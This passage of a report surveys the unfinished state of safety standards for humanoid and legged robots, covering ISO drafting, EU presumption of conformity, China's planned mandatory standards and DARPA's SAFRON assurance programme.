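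Manufacturers of humanoid robots also cannot yet point to a finished standard. When work on one was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, explained that the driverless truck standard excludes robots that balance actively, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard leaves out industry. ISO is now drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that would become unstable without power, and the text had reached the committee stage by June 2026. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives July 2025 as the start of the work and three years as its length, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

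In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that a guide had reviewed five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. One of them, the new edition of the service robot standard ISO 13482, was in its final approval stage. A product that meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the maker of a walking robot has to argue directly that the robot meets the regulation's requirements, so the quality of its own safety argument matters more.

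China may make some of its standards compulsory. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Chinese industry ministry announced a consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids. The plans include mechanical and electrical safety as well as ethics. Under the ethics plan, a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. These are plans to write standards, so nobody can test a robot against them yet.

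Examiners will also need better methods. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, considers current ways of assuring learning systems inadequate for robots that take instructions in natural language in open settings. It lists hallucination, false confidence and deliberate manipulation of the model as dangers. Its SAFRON programme, which stopped taking proposals in January 2025 and is still running, aims to find ways to assure such robots. The new European rules will apply from January regardless, and the first notified bodies to receive this kind of safety argument will have to judge it with methods made for robots with narrower jobs.
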